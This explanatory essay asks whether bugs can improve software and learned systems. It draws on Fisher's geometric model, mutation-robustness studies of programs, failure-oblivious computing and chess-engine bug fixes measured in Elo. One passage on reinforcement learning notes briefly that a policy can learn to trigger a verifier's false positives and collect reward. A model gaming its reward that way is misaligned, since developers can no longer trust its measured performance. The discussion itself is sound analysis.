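# Can a bug make a system better? Errors in ordinary software and in learned systems

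## What the claim says, and how a learned system is made

A software bug is a fault in a computer program, anything from a mistyped character to a wrong assumption about leap years. Bugs usually make programs work worse, as most people assume, but there are exceptions. Some of the oddest come from learned systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. People write the instructions that determine what conventional software does, whereas a learned system's behaviour comes from training on data.

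### What counts as a bug, and what counts as worse

The claim that bugs usually make a program worse needs a definition of "bug" that does not already include "worse", and everyday usage does not provide one. Stephen Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) starts from that usage, in which people know what they want a program to do and call it a bug when the program unexpectedly does something else. On this definition, a fault that improved the program would not count as a bug, so nobody could produce a counter-example and the claim would tell us very little.

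Later in the same essay, Wolfram ties the word "bug" to a specification, meaning a separate statement of what the program should do. A program always does exactly what its text determines, so a bug appears only when someone compares the program with something other than that text.

The most useful definition of a bug here is a place where a program differs from what its author meant to write, whether or not the result is worse. If a programmer types a plus instead of a minus, that is a bug even if every user prefers the result. Carrying out a bad plan exactly as intended is a design mistake, not a bug. Learned systems also have faults outside any program, in their data or their chips, and the broader word "error" covers those.

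"Performance" is also ambiguous. It can mean speed, a measured score, or how well the system serves its intended purpose. Suppose a program meant to sort numbers in ascending order has a bug that makes it ignore the last item in each list. It runs slightly faster, and it still gets full marks on a test where every list ends with its largest number. On any other list, it gives a wrong answer. The bug has made the program faster and worse at sorting without changing its test score, so a claim that "performance" went up or down is unclear unless it specifies which meaning is intended.

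### Why a random change usually hurts

The best argument for the claim comes from evolutionary biology. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how often a random mutation could improve an organism that already fits its surroundings fairly well. He compared the organism to a microscope that is nearly in focus. Turning all the knobs at random will probably blur the image, and big turns are worse than small ones.

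Fisher's geometric model turns this into a calculation. It treats an organism as a point in a space of n dimensions, one for each trait, with a single best point somewhere in that space. The organism sits at distance z from the best point. A mutation moves it by a step of length r in a random direction, and the mutation helps if the organism ends up closer than before. For large n, as Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, state the result, the chance of that is about

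1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below x.

To derive the formula, let u be the cosine of the angle between the step and the straight line to the best point, so that u is 1 for a step directly towards it and 0 for a step at right angles. After the step, the squared distance is z² − 2zru + r², which is smaller than z² exactly when u is greater than r/2z. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given line, and u varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The threshold r/2z is therefore r√n/2z standard deviations above zero.

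With n = 100 and a step one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum (r/z = 0.1), the threshold lies half a standard deviation from the mean, and about 31% of random steps help. With r/z = 0.4, it lies two standard deviations from the mean, and about 2% help. Adding dimensions has the same effect as lengthening the step. At n = 10,000, a random step with r/z = 0.1 has about one chance in 3.5 million of helping.

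Even the 31% makes random change look slightly better than it is. Since u averages zero, the average squared distance after a step is z² + r², which is larger than before whatever the size of the step. Very small steps help almost half the time, but they help very little. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, recounts how the geneticist Motoo Kimura used this to argue against Fisher's own conclusion that evolution proceeds by tiny changes. Kimura reasoned that a small improvement is easily lost by chance, so mutations of middling size contribute most to adaptation. At the optimum, where z is zero, every step leads away, so any change makes a perfectly tuned system worse.

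Applied to software, the argument is that years of tuning have brought a working program close to its optimum. A bug is a change made without regard to what the program needs, so it should usually make the program worse. By the same reasoning, exceptions are more likely in systems that nobody has tuned well and among errors that change the system only slightly.

How far Fisher's formula applies to programs depends on his model's assumptions, and several of them look doubtful for programs. One is that fitness has a single peak. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, review experiments that measured how combinations of mutations affect bacteria under different drugs. In one study, 14 of 15 such fitness landscapes had several peaks. When there are several peaks, a system can sit at a local optimum, a setting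 that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. A large random jump may then be the only way out, and Fisher's formula doesn't account for this.

Changes also interact. Hwang and colleagues point out that two mutations that each help can overshoot the target when they occur together. Nichol and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which two mutations are harmful separately but beneficial together. The software equivalent is a pair of bugs that cancel out, so fixing only one of them makes the program worse.

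Fisher also assumed that each mutation changes every trait at once, whereas *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) lets a mutation change one parameter at a time. If the sizes of the changes are spread evenly up to the largest that could help, its formula gives a mutation roughly a 15% chance of being an improvement with 100 parameters and about 10% with 10,000. The paper considers these chances unrealistically high for living things and infers that real mutations must be larger. The difference between these assumptions matters for software, where one fault may affect a single function and another may affect everything downstream.

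The target may also move. In the classical model, more complex organisms approach the optimum in smaller steps, but *Fisher's geometric model with a moving optimum* finds that they take larger steps when the optimum moves. The target for software also moves when its users start to want something new.

The weakest part of the analogy is probably the step length. In Fisher's space, r measures how far the behaviour moves, and nobody can tell that from a program's text. Deleting one character can stop a program from running, while rewriting a whole line may change nothing that any test detects (a neutral mutation). Bugs also don't point in random directions, because people make characteristic mistakes, such as counting one item too many or too few, and the faulty text usually looks very similar to what they meant to write.

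### How training sets the weights

The learned systems discussed here are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. People write a training program to set the weights rather than writing them by hand. The program starts with random weights, which produce meaningless output, and then adjusts them.

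For a language model, the first stage is pre-training. The data is an enormous body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program feeds a passage into the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes the objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. In pre-training, the objective is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. A lower loss is better. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

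The program then works out, for each weight separately, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope).

Then it takes the next batch of text and does the same again, over and over, until the data or the budget runs out.

Unlike Fisher's blind steps, each training step follows slopes that give the downhill direction in all the dimensions at once, so a small enough step lowers the loss on that batch unless the slopes are already zero. The program also recomputes the slopes from the current weights each time, so if some accident knocks the weights off course, later steps can bring them back. In conventional software, a wrong line stays wrong until somebody changes it. But training always corrects the weights towards the objective as the program states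 it, so if the objective itself is wrong, every later step builds the error further into the weights.

Pre-training produces a network that continues text plausibly. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a verifier gives each output a number called the reward, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. In this role the model is called the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs. The verifier may be a short program that compares an answer with a key, or a second neural network that has learned from people's judgements.

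Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are right. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.25. In a common form of the method, the training program compares each reward with this average. It raises the probability of each right attempt in proportion to its surplus of 0.75 and lowers that of each wrong attempt in proportion to its shortfall of 0.25. The policy is not given a model solution, so the reward is its only information about what the developers wanted.

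### Where an error can sit

An error can enter this process at six places, with different consequences.

| Place | An example | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Worked exercises with wrong answers | The weights |
| Objective or reward | A verifier that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2" | The weights |
| Training code | A program that silently drops part of every batch | The weights |
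| Hardware | A chip that now and then returns a wrong product | The weights during training, the outputs afterwards |
| Test | A wrong entry in the answer key | The measured score |
| Software that runs the finished model | A program that rounds the weights too coarsely | The outputs, while the stored weights stay as they were |

Only some of these are bugs in the strict sense, since the data, the chip and the answer key are not programs. The verifier's mistake in the table is a false negative, because it rejects a correct output. Accepting a wrong output would be a false positive, which is exploitable if the policy can learn to trigger it and collect reward.

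A wrong answer key in the test doesn't change the system directly, but it can do harm if developers use the score to decide which version to keep. An error in one row can also show up in another. When the training data includes test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, the error in the data produces a test score that overstates what the model can do.

### A line to fix, or no line

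Boyd Kane's *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, published in October 2025, sets out the contrast that people usually draw between ordinary software and learned systems. Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued about the essay at length under the title *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI*. Kane says the public has learned that bugs can do great damage and that somebody can fix them. He argues that the second lesson does not apply to learned systems.

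In conventional software, the fault is in the code. Someone can follow the program step by step, find the faulty line and change it, and that bug will not come back. In a trained model, according to Kane, bad behaviour comes mostly from the training data, which nobody has read. FineWeb, a popular collection of training text, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take one person over 85,000 years to read. No one can trace a wrong answer back to the passages that caused it. Developers instead retrain the model with more or cleaner data, and afterwards they know only that the fault is gone for the prompts they tried.

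An earlier essay, *AI is not software*, took the contrast further, arguing that the word "software" is misleading for AI because with software, humans decide what the computer should do. That draws the boundary too sharply, because compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, generate code that no human has written or will read, and people readily call the result software.

Some of Kane's critics on Hacker News made more specific objections. One pointed out that a model can give wrong answers even if its data and training are sound, because the program that runs it usually picks each token by weighted random choice. Another disputed Kane's statement that bad behaviour reflects "significant fractions of the dataset" and linked to a contrary result. A data scientist replied that a significant fraction need not be a large one. Others doubted that ordinary repairs are so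 reliable. One had often seen people make code worse by trying to fix it, and another said that a clumsy workaround can improve the product while making the code worse. These are anecdotes from pseudonymous programmers, but they fit what the biologists report about changes that interact.

Kane's contrast holds in a narrower form. No line in the weights corresponds to a trained behaviour, so a programmer cannot correct the behaviour by hand as they would correct a line of code. The training program, a verifier written as code and the software that runs the model do have lines, and a programmer can find and fix bugs in them. But the fix does not change weights that the faulty program has already produced, and changing those requires training again.

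People who have a program's code still cannot always foresee what it will do. Wolfram's essay illustrates this with Turing machines, the simplest standard model of a computer. In a Turing machine, a head moves along a tape of symbols, and a small table of rules determines what it writes, where it moves next and which internal state it enters. One of Wolfram's machines has three states and two symbols, so it has six rules. Given a number n in binary, it appears to compute n + 1, but given 7, it returns 9. It fails for every number whose binary form ends in 111, because the head overwrites digits on its way back that it should leave unchanged. Other machines of the same size first fail at 15, and one with four states is correct up to 62 but returns 72 for 63.

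None of these machines contains a bug as defined above, because Wolfram found them by running through all the possible rule tables, and no author meant to write anything else. But programs with authors present the same difficulty. A person can have all six rules in view and still be wrong about the input 7, and a long run of passed tests may be weak evidence about the next one. Wolfram attributes this to computational irreducibility, his term for cases in which the only way to find out what a program does is to run it. An established theorem shows that no general method can settle such questions for every program. Wolfram's own thesis is that the difficulty turns up almost everywhere, even among tiny programs, though he gives an exception: a two-state machine for which he obtained a formal proof that it computes n + 1 for every n. He expects no such certainty about neural networks, where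 training assembles something that works without leaving a mechanism that people can follow.

He also sees a case for tolerating some bugs. Among programs as low-level as Turing machines, a search that allows a few wrong outputs can find a shorter program than one that allows none, because approximate fits are easier to find than exact ones. He expects no such benefit in a language whose building blocks already match what people want to compute.

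## Random changes to ordinary programs

In Fisher's geometric model, almost every change either helps or harms. Programs can be changed in many ways that do neither. They are also easier to experiment on than organisms, because a researcher can make thousands of copies, edit each one at random and run them all. Each edited copy has a bug in the sense used here, because it differs from what the program's author meant to write.

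### How many random edits pass the tests

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013) made random changes to 22 programs totaling more than 150,000 lines of code. Fourteen were production software, including the text-search tool grep and the web server lighttpd. Four came from a collection that researchers use to study software testing, and four were short sorting programs.

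The researchers used three kinds of edit, none of which involved writing new code. A copy duplicates a piece of the program and inserts it at a random place, a delete removes a piece, and a swap exchanges two pieces. The researchers applied the edits both to statements in the C source code and to assembly instructions, the smaller steps that a compiler produces from those statements. For each program and each kind of edit, they made at least 200 different variants, each with a single edit.

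An edit counted as neutral if the variant compiled and passed every test in the program's test suite, the set of checks that developers run to confirm that a program still works. A program's mutational robustness is then

variants that compile and pass every test ÷ all variants.

To avoid inflating this number, the researchers edited only code that the tests run, because an edit anywhere else would pass automatically. They also counted variants that compiled to identical instructions only once.

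Most of the random edits broke something, but an average of 36.8% were neutral, meaning they left the test results unchanged. The average was 33.9% for edits to source code and 39.6% for edits to assembly, and no program had a rate below 21.2%.

One of the paper's examples comes from quicksort, a standard sorting method. Quicksort picks an item from the list, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then calls itself on each part. The program ends with these two statements:

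```
quick(left, r);
quick(l, right);
```

The first call sorts the left part and the second sorts the right part. The edit swaps the two calls. Suppose the earlier steps have left 4, 2 on the left and 9, 7 on the right. The original program turns 4, 2 into 2, 4 and then 9, 7 into 7, 9. The edited program sorts the right part first. Neither call touches the other's items, so both versions finish with 2, 4, 7, 9.

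Adding a second copy of the first of the two lines directly after it would sort the left part twice, which wastes time but gives the same output. Deleting the first line would leave 4, 2 in the wrong order, and almost any test would catch that.

### Whether weak tests explain the result

Many "neutral" edits may be harmful ones that the tests missed. To check this, Schulte and colleagues compared programs whose tests differed in quality. In the sorting programs, whose tests ran every statement and every assembly instruction, 26.7% of edits were neutral. In the programs from the testing collection, which had thousands of tests each and nearly complete coverage, 29.8% were neutral. In the production software, whose tests ran only about 38% of the code on average, 43.7% were neutral.

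The researchers conclude that poor tests do not fully explain the robustness, and the results for the sorting programs support this. But the same results suggest that weak tests inflate the overall average. For well-tested code, the share of edits that pass is probably closer to between a quarter and a third. When the researchers replaced the tests for bubble sort, another simple sorting method, with a check that the program compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of edits passed, compared with about 27% under the proper tests.

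They also read 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Ten changed internal variables in ways that never affected the output, and six did some redundant work. One had lost an optimisation, so it would sort more slowly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, which the specification allowed. Anyone who needed the original spacing would call those twelve broken, so even a judgement made by hand depends on what the program is supposed to do.

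*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (Harrand, Allier and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on six widely used Java libraries whose tests cover between 70% and 96% of the statements. Adding, deleting or replacing statements produced 180,207 variants, of which 98,225 compiled and 23,445 also passed every test. The paper reports a neutral rate of 23.9%, the share of compiled variants that passed, and describes it as similar to the earlier result. However, the earlier study counted variants that did not compile as failures, and by that definition the Java rate is 13%. Part of the gap may come from the language, because Java's compiler checks types strictly and rejects many edits before they can run.

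The Java study has better evidence on whether more testing would expose the neutral edits. Harrand and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many tests ran a statement and how often edits to it were neutral; in a linear model, the number of tests explained about 0.2% of the variation. If more testing would expose neutral edits, heavily tested statements should have far fewer of them. The kind of edit mattered much more. Among variants that compiled, about 52% of additions were neutral, compared with 22% of deletions and 15% of replacements. An added assignment often does nothing because the program overwrites the value before using it.

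Even a large number of tests can miss a bug. One neutral variant in the Java study replaced the whole body of a method that converts a description of a data type into a form the program can save, so that the method just returned its input. The method ran about 6,000 times under 624 tests, and all of them passed. Harrand and colleagues classify the lost feature as optional, but a user who relied on it would call its loss a bug. Other examples are more convincing. One deletes a line from a function that computes hash keys, the numbers a program uses to file items for quick retrieval. Many different formulas work for this, as long as the same item always gets the same number.

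### How often a random edit helps

A neutral edit does no detectable harm, but it isn't necessarily an improvement. To measure how often edits help, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs, modeled on common programming mistakes, in each of 11 programs. For each bug, they wrote and held back a test that would reveal it. They then generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, using only the original tests to determine neutrality, and checked whether any variant passed one of the hidden tests.

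On average, 18.8 of the 5,000 variants (about 0.4%) repaired at least one planted bug. Only about a third of random edits are neutral, so roughly one edit in 800 repaired a bug without failing any existing test. That is far below the near-even odds that Fisher's model gives for very small steps, but the count includes only repairs to five particular bugs, not other benefits such as speed.

Results also varied widely between programs. Three of them accounted for 176 of the 207 successful variants, while three others had none. Searching 20,000 variants instead of 5,000 did not help. One bug that no variant repaired was a call to the wrong function. The edits could only rearrange existing code, so a repair would have required the right call, with the right inputs, to exist already elsewhere in the program.

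Only 3% of the repairs changed the line that contained the planted bug, and 88% were more than five lines away. The rest worked by changing other code so that the bug no longer had any effect, like the cancelling pairs of errors described earlier. When the researchers planted more bugs in one program, the number that random edits repaired rose almost in proportion. This fits the expectation that lucky errors are more common in systems with more left to fix.

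### How selection turns rare luck into a gain

Besides measuring the repairs, the hidden tests distinguished the 18.8 useful variants from the other 4,981. Without those tests, a developer who picked a variant at random would almost certainly have gained nothing. A developer who accepted random edits without running any tests would have done worse, because nearly two in three break the program.

If each edit independently has one chance in 800 of helping, the chance that at least one of N edits helps is

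1 − (1 − 1/800)^N.

The chance of finding at least one helpful edit is about 63% after 800 edits and 95% after 2,400. The average edit is just as harmful as before, but that doesn't matter to someone who tests every variant and keeps the best one, except that they have to run the failures too. The formula also assumes that a helpful edit exists, and the search found none for three of the 11 programs.

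Automated program repair tries to fix real faults by editing software at random and keeping the versions that pass more tests. In a 2012 study cited by Schulte and colleagues, Le Goues and colleagues reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs this way for $8 each. This kind of repair is a form of genetic improvement, which *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) defines as automated search for a better version of an existing program. A better version may give fewer wrong answers, run faster or use less energy. The edits can be very simple. The tool in *MAGPIE* (2022) inserts, deletes and replaces lines or statements, changes numbers and operators, and adjusts compiler settings.

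Some gains are large. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* cites a version of Bowtie2, a widely used tool for analysing DNA sequences, that ran 70 times faster on average. The original was therefore far from the fastest program for the task, however carefully its developers had checked its answers. *A Search for Improved Performance in Regular Expressions* (2017) notes that one of the most effective ways to speed up a program is to remove unnecessary work, which helps explain why a blind deletion sometimes succeeds.

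The same paper describes an existing program as a local optimum that the search has to escape. Neutral edits are one way to do this, because they let the search change the program repeatedly without ever breaking it. Schulte and colleagues took a sorting program of fewer than 200 assembly instructions and applied 250 neutral edits, one after another. The program still passed its tests, and further edits were less likely to break it than they had been at the start.

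Selection keeps changes that score well on the tests. With tests as weak as those in the earlier sorting example, a search for faster programs would keep the bug that skips the last item of every list.

More recent systems use a language model to propose the edits. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that the model's edits passed the tests more often than random ones when the prompt gave enough detail. However, random statement edits produced the largest speed-up, 508 milliseconds, compared with 395 for the best of the model's edits. One best result from each method is weak evidence for ranking them, but it shows that a method can produce more working variants without finding the fastest one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also uses language models, though much stronger ones, to propose changes to a program, and it uses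 automatic scoring to select which versions to keep.

### Programs that run through their errors

Errors can also arise while a program runs, and it may still finish its job. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) studied memory errors in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. In a typical case, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory and then writes more data than fits. In the C language, the excess can overwrite whatever is next in memory, which may crash the program or let an attacker take it over. The usual safe remedy is to check every memory access and stop the program at the first illegal one.

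Rinard and colleagues built a compiler whose programs keep running after an invalid memory access. The programs discard invalid writes and use made-up values for invalid reads. These values run through the small whole numbers, because a constant could trap a program in an endless loop. For example, the file manager Midnight Commander sometimes searches past the end of its data for a slash and hangs if none ever appears.

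The researchers compiled five programs with an ordinary compiler, with one that makes a program stop at its first memory error, and with their own. The programs were Midnight Commander, the web server Apache, the mail server Sendmail and the mail readers Pine and Mutt, all with documented security holes. With the ordinary compiler, inputs that triggered these holes corrupted memory and crashed the programs. The version of Sendmail that stopped at errors was unusable, because Sendmail made a memory error every time it checked for work. All five programs kept working when the researchers used their own compiler. Under repeated attack, the researchers' version of Apache handled 5.7 times as many requests as the version that stopped at errors, which kept having to restart its processes.

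In Mutt, ignoring an error can lead back to normal behaviour. Mutt converts the name of a mail folder from one text encoding to another and reserves space for twice the original length, but the name can grow by a factor of up to 7/3. The version built with the new compiler drops the characters that don't fit and requests a folder with the shortened name from the mail server. The server replies that no such folder exists. Mutt already has code to handle that reply, so the user can go on reading other mail.

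The user is better off because Mutt carries on with a wrong value instead of stopping. The bug itself has not improved anything, and the user still cannot open that folder. With the extra checks, programs usually take less than twice as long to run, but occasionally take eight or more times as long.

Rinard and colleagues attribute the result to short error propagation. A server handles one request, replies and starts on another, so an error in handling one request rarely affects the next. They expected errors to do more harm in numerical programs, where one wrong number can affect the rest of a calculation, but they did not test any.

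The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that changing a single bit in software can have drastic consequences. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) tested how often small changes do. They took ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines and changed one value, once, in each run. In one experiment they added 1 to a whole number, and in the other they reversed a true-or-false value, which often sends the program down a different path. They repeated this for every such value, each time the program used it, on a fixed set of inputs. They checked each program's output in full, so partly right answers did not count. For the compression program, for instance, decompressing the result had to restore the original text.

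Of 2,917,701 disturbed runs, 67.76% still produced a correct output. The programs differed widely.

| Program | Task | Correct after adding 1 | Correct after reversing true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| canny | Finding edges in images | 94% | 72% |
| laguerre | Solving polynomial equations | 90% | 84% |
| lcs | Finding the longest common sequence | 89% | 55% |
| quicksort | Sorting | 77% | 47% |
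| zip | Compressing text | 76% | 0.8% |
| sudoku | Solving sudoku puzzles | 68% | 53% |
| rsa | Encryption | 54% | 50% |
| linreg | Fitting a line to data | 47% | 0.04% |
| rc4 | Encryption | 38% | 8% |
| md5 | Computing a fingerprint of a text | 29% | 1% |

The two numerical programs, laguerre and linreg, behaved very differently, so Rinard and colleagues' warning about numerical work seems too broad. Laguerre repeatedly refines its answer until it is accurate enough, so a disturbance usually just adds steps. Neural network training can recover from a disturbance in a similar way. Canny averages the brightness of neighbouring pixels, so a small error in one of them disappears. Quicksort gives the right result whichever item it picks to divide the list. But md5 is meant to produce a completely different fingerprint if the text changes at all, so a mistake during its calculation will probably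 change the result.

The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. In lcs, adding 1 to the length of a table used a little extra memory but never changed the result, while subtracting 1 made every run fail.

Danglot and colleagues warn that their percentages may be too high, because some disturbances were harmless only for the inputs they used. In md5, cutting one loop short usually did no harm with texts of 100 characters, but it produced the wrong output for a text of 10,000 characters.

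## Chess engines that lose strength when a bug is fixed

Most of the experiments above recorded whether programs still gave correct outputs. Chess engines allow a finer measurement. An engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. A bug seldom stops it from producing a legal move. Its author can make the versions with and without the bug play each other thousands of times and measure the bug's effect in rating points. Performance here means measured strength in games against other engines.

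### What a rating point is worth

The rating scale takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two engines with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 55 points raises the stronger engine's expected score to about 58%, and a lead of 200 raises it to about 76%. Between nearly equal engines, each point of lead adds about 0.14 percentage points.

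Chance easily hides a lead that small. If half the games between two nearly equal versions end in draws, the 95% margin of error after N games is roughly 482/√N Elo. That is about 15 points after 1,000 games, 1.5 after 100,000, and 1 after 230,000. Next Chess Move, a site that measures new versions of the engine Stockfish, reports similar margins of about 13 points after some 1,170 games. In *SPRT questions*, Blass posted a Stockfish test that was still undecided after 233,707 games.

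### What engine authors report

Much of the evidence on bugs in chess engines comes from TalkChess, a forum for people who write them. In June 2020 Kreuzer, in *Just found a 55 elo bug in SlowChess 2.1*, described a bug that had seriously weakened his engine. SlowChess keeps a record of how well each move has done for each type of piece, and uses it to decide which moves to examine first and which to examine only briefly. When one move turns out best, the program should lower the records of the others it tried. The faulty code looked up all of them under the type of piece that had made the best move. If a knight had made the best move, a rejected bishop move lowered the record of a knight move instead, sometimes one that no knight can make.

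Kreuzer measured the loss over 6,000 fast games. The margin of error for that many games is at most about 9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a loss of 55. Feh, in *Just found a 55 elo bug in SlowChess 2.1*, found the size unsurprising because the move records are worth hundreds of points to an engine. In the same thread, Martin Sedlak wrote that his own repairs typically brought no measurable gain, and Andreas Matthies, the author of RubiChess, complained that fixing each of the "bugs" he had found lately had lowered his engine's Elo.

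In *Haven't happend to you?*, Serrano reported the same frustration with his engine Rodin that Matthies had described. Another engine developer replied that no bug had ever made his engine stronger, but that some of his repairs had weakened it. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, agreed that this happens but thought a repair was far more likely to leave the program playing no better.

Hyatt's remark is plausible because many edits to ordinary programs are neutral, and engines have extra protection against bugs. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, calls chess programs "surprisingly robust". He had seen engines with horrendous errors still play reasonable chess. One faulty term may skew a position's score, but the engine compares a huge number of continuations and still scores everything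 else, such as who has more pieces.

All of this is testimony, and some of it does not hold up when checked. Swafford (2021), in *have you ever accepted a change knowing it's an ELO loss?*, asked other engine developers about changes that had made their engines weaker. Marcel Vanthoor described a bug in his engine Rustic, which stores earlier results in groups of four and sometimes checked only three of them before overwriting one. The correct version was slower, and he wrote that this lowered the engine's rating by 100 Elo. When another poster found that suspicious, Vanthoor corrected the figure to 10 and added that his margin of error was about 15, so the engine might not have become weaker.

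The forums also attract odd stories, since few people start a thread to announce that a repair changed nothing. Kreuzer says he usually fixes bugs without measuring the effect. An author who tests harmless repairs with 1,000 games each will, by chance, see a drop in about half of them, and a drop of more than 8 points in about one in seven. The reports establish that some repairs are followed by worse results, but they can't show how often the repair is the cause.

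### The evidence from Stockfish

Stockfish offers better evidence because its volunteers test proposed changes on a shared system called Fishtest and publish the results. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest uses a sequential test, which has no fixed number of games. The test compares how well the results so far fit two hypotheses about the change, one for each of the test's bounds. It normally stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

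Many fixes go through a non-regression test with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 Elo. A fix has to do no noticeable harm, but it does not have to make the engine stronger. By the standard approximation for such tests, a fix with no effect passes about 90% of the time, and one that weakens the engine by one point still passes about a third of the time. The bounds are in normalized Elo, which adjusts for how often games end in draws. In the next example, one normalized point is worth about half an ordinary one. Developers of weaker engines accept much cruder tests. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* suggests bounds of −10 and 0 for engines outside the top 200.

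In November 2025 the developers repaired issue 5023, a fault that could leave Stockfish stuck during a search. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025) gives the results. In 126,368 fast games against the unrepaired version, the repaired one won 32,607, lost 32,489 and drew 61,272. Its score was

(32,607 + 61,272/2) / 126,368 = 50.047%,

or about +0.3 Elo. The margin of error is about 1 point, somewhat less than the earlier formula gives, because Fishtest analyses games in pairs. Even after all those games, nobody can tell whether the repair made Stockfish slightly stronger or slightly weaker. Its benefit is that the engine no longer gets stuck.

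Two other fixes had similar results. One stopped the engine from wrongly discarding moves when its king was in check (Next Chess Move, *Fix incorrect pruning in qsearch*). The other corrected the inputs to Stockfish's neural network (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260409-1953*, 2026). The last column of the table is calculated from the published results.

| Fix | Games | Wins | Losses | Change in Elo |
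|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 5023, fast games | 126,368 | 32,607 | 32,489 | +0.3 ± 1.0 |
| Issue 5023, slower games | 114,786 | 29,097 | 28,976 | +0.4 ± 0.9 |
| Network inputs, fast games | 51,104 | 13,376 | 13,180 | +1.3 ± 1.5 |
| Network inputs, slower games | 101,256 | 25,867 | 25,732 | +0.5 ± 1.0 |
| Wrongly discarded moves | 21,672 | 2,339 | 2,230 | +1.7 ± 2.1 |

Zero is within the margin of error every time, which supports Hyatt. But these fixes all passed their tests and went into Stockfish, so the table is also a biased sample, in the opposite direction from the forums. According to Fishtest's answers to common questions, the estimated gains of successful changes are biased for this reason. A change can also pass and still do harm. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020) records that the developers withdrew five accepted changes after a later test showed a loss, and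 decided to make the test bounds stricter.

The best-documented Stockfish repair that failed its test concerns repeated positions. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, but Stockfish scored it as a draw the second time. Schüle, in *Stockfish bug*, called this a bug because the engine could mistake a losing move for a drawing one and so miss a better move. Others defended it as a design decision, arguing that a player who can force a repetition once can probably do so again, and that stopping at the second occurrence leaves the engine fewer moves to examine. If the developers intended the shortcut, it isn't a bug in the sense used here.

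*Massive blunders*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, reports that Fishtest rejected a repair because it lost 1.5 Elo. That figure may be the test's lower bound rather than a measured loss, since lucasart, in *Stockfish bug*, gives the bounds as −1.5 and +4.5. lucasart also points out that failing such a test does not prove a loss. With those bounds, a repair that had no effect on strength would fail about four times in five. The same repair in lucasart's own engine gained about 5 Elo over 9,000 games, with a margin of error about as large, and lucasart allowed that the true effect might be zero.

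In another, later Lichess thread, *Strange evaluation*, one poster gives a simpler version of the story, in which fixing how Stockfish handles repetitions made the engine slightly weaker, so the team decided to leave the bug in. A reply says the team eventually fixed it.

Users also want more from an engine than strength in games. Many use Stockfish to analyse positions, where a wrong score matters even if it would never lose a game. A change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) kept the engine from losing track of checkmates it had already found. With the change, the engine found mates in 3,437 of 6,554 test positions, up from 3,337. The change passed the test in fast games but failed the one in slower games. A few months earlier, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1306* (2025), the developers had reversed an accepted simplification because it made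 the engine worse at finding mates.

### Tuning around a bug

Correctly fixing a bug can weaken a chess engine because the rest of the engine has been tuned to work with the bug. An engine contains many numbers that can't be derived from theory, such as how unpromising a move must look before the engine skips it. Developers change a number, play games, and keep the change if the results improve. Stockfish's developers partly automate this with an algorithm that varies many numbers at once. If a bug is present throughout tuning, this process favors the settings that work best with it.

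Suppose a bug makes an engine count some threats twice, so its scores swing too widely. With correct scores, the engine would play best if it skipped any move that looks more than 100 points (one pawn) worse than the best one. With the bug, that setting discards good moves, so the author chooses 130 after testing. When the author later fixes the bug, the scores swing less but the setting is still 130, so the engine wastes time on bad moves. If correcting the scores adds 5 Elo and the wrong setting loses 8, the repaired engine tests 3 Elo weaker than before. Retuning the setting to 100 would make it 5 Elo stronger instead, but an author who stops at the first result will put the bug back.

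In Fisher's terms, tuning has brought the engine to a local optimum, and fixing the bug moves it away. Fixing the bug and retuning the engine resemble the mutations that are harmful separately but beneficial together.

Several chess engine authors suspect that fixing a bug has made their engine weaker. Ratta, in *Argh, my program gets worse test suite results after bugfix*, fixed two bugs in the engine RattateChess, which then solved 62 of 381 test positions, down from 109. One reply suggested that Ratta might have chosen the thresholds for skipping moves while the bugs were present. One of the fixes was also faulty, and correcting it recovered a little of the lost score. Ratta said the engine played much better in real games after the fixes because it no longer blundered, so the lower test score didn't mean that it had become weaker.

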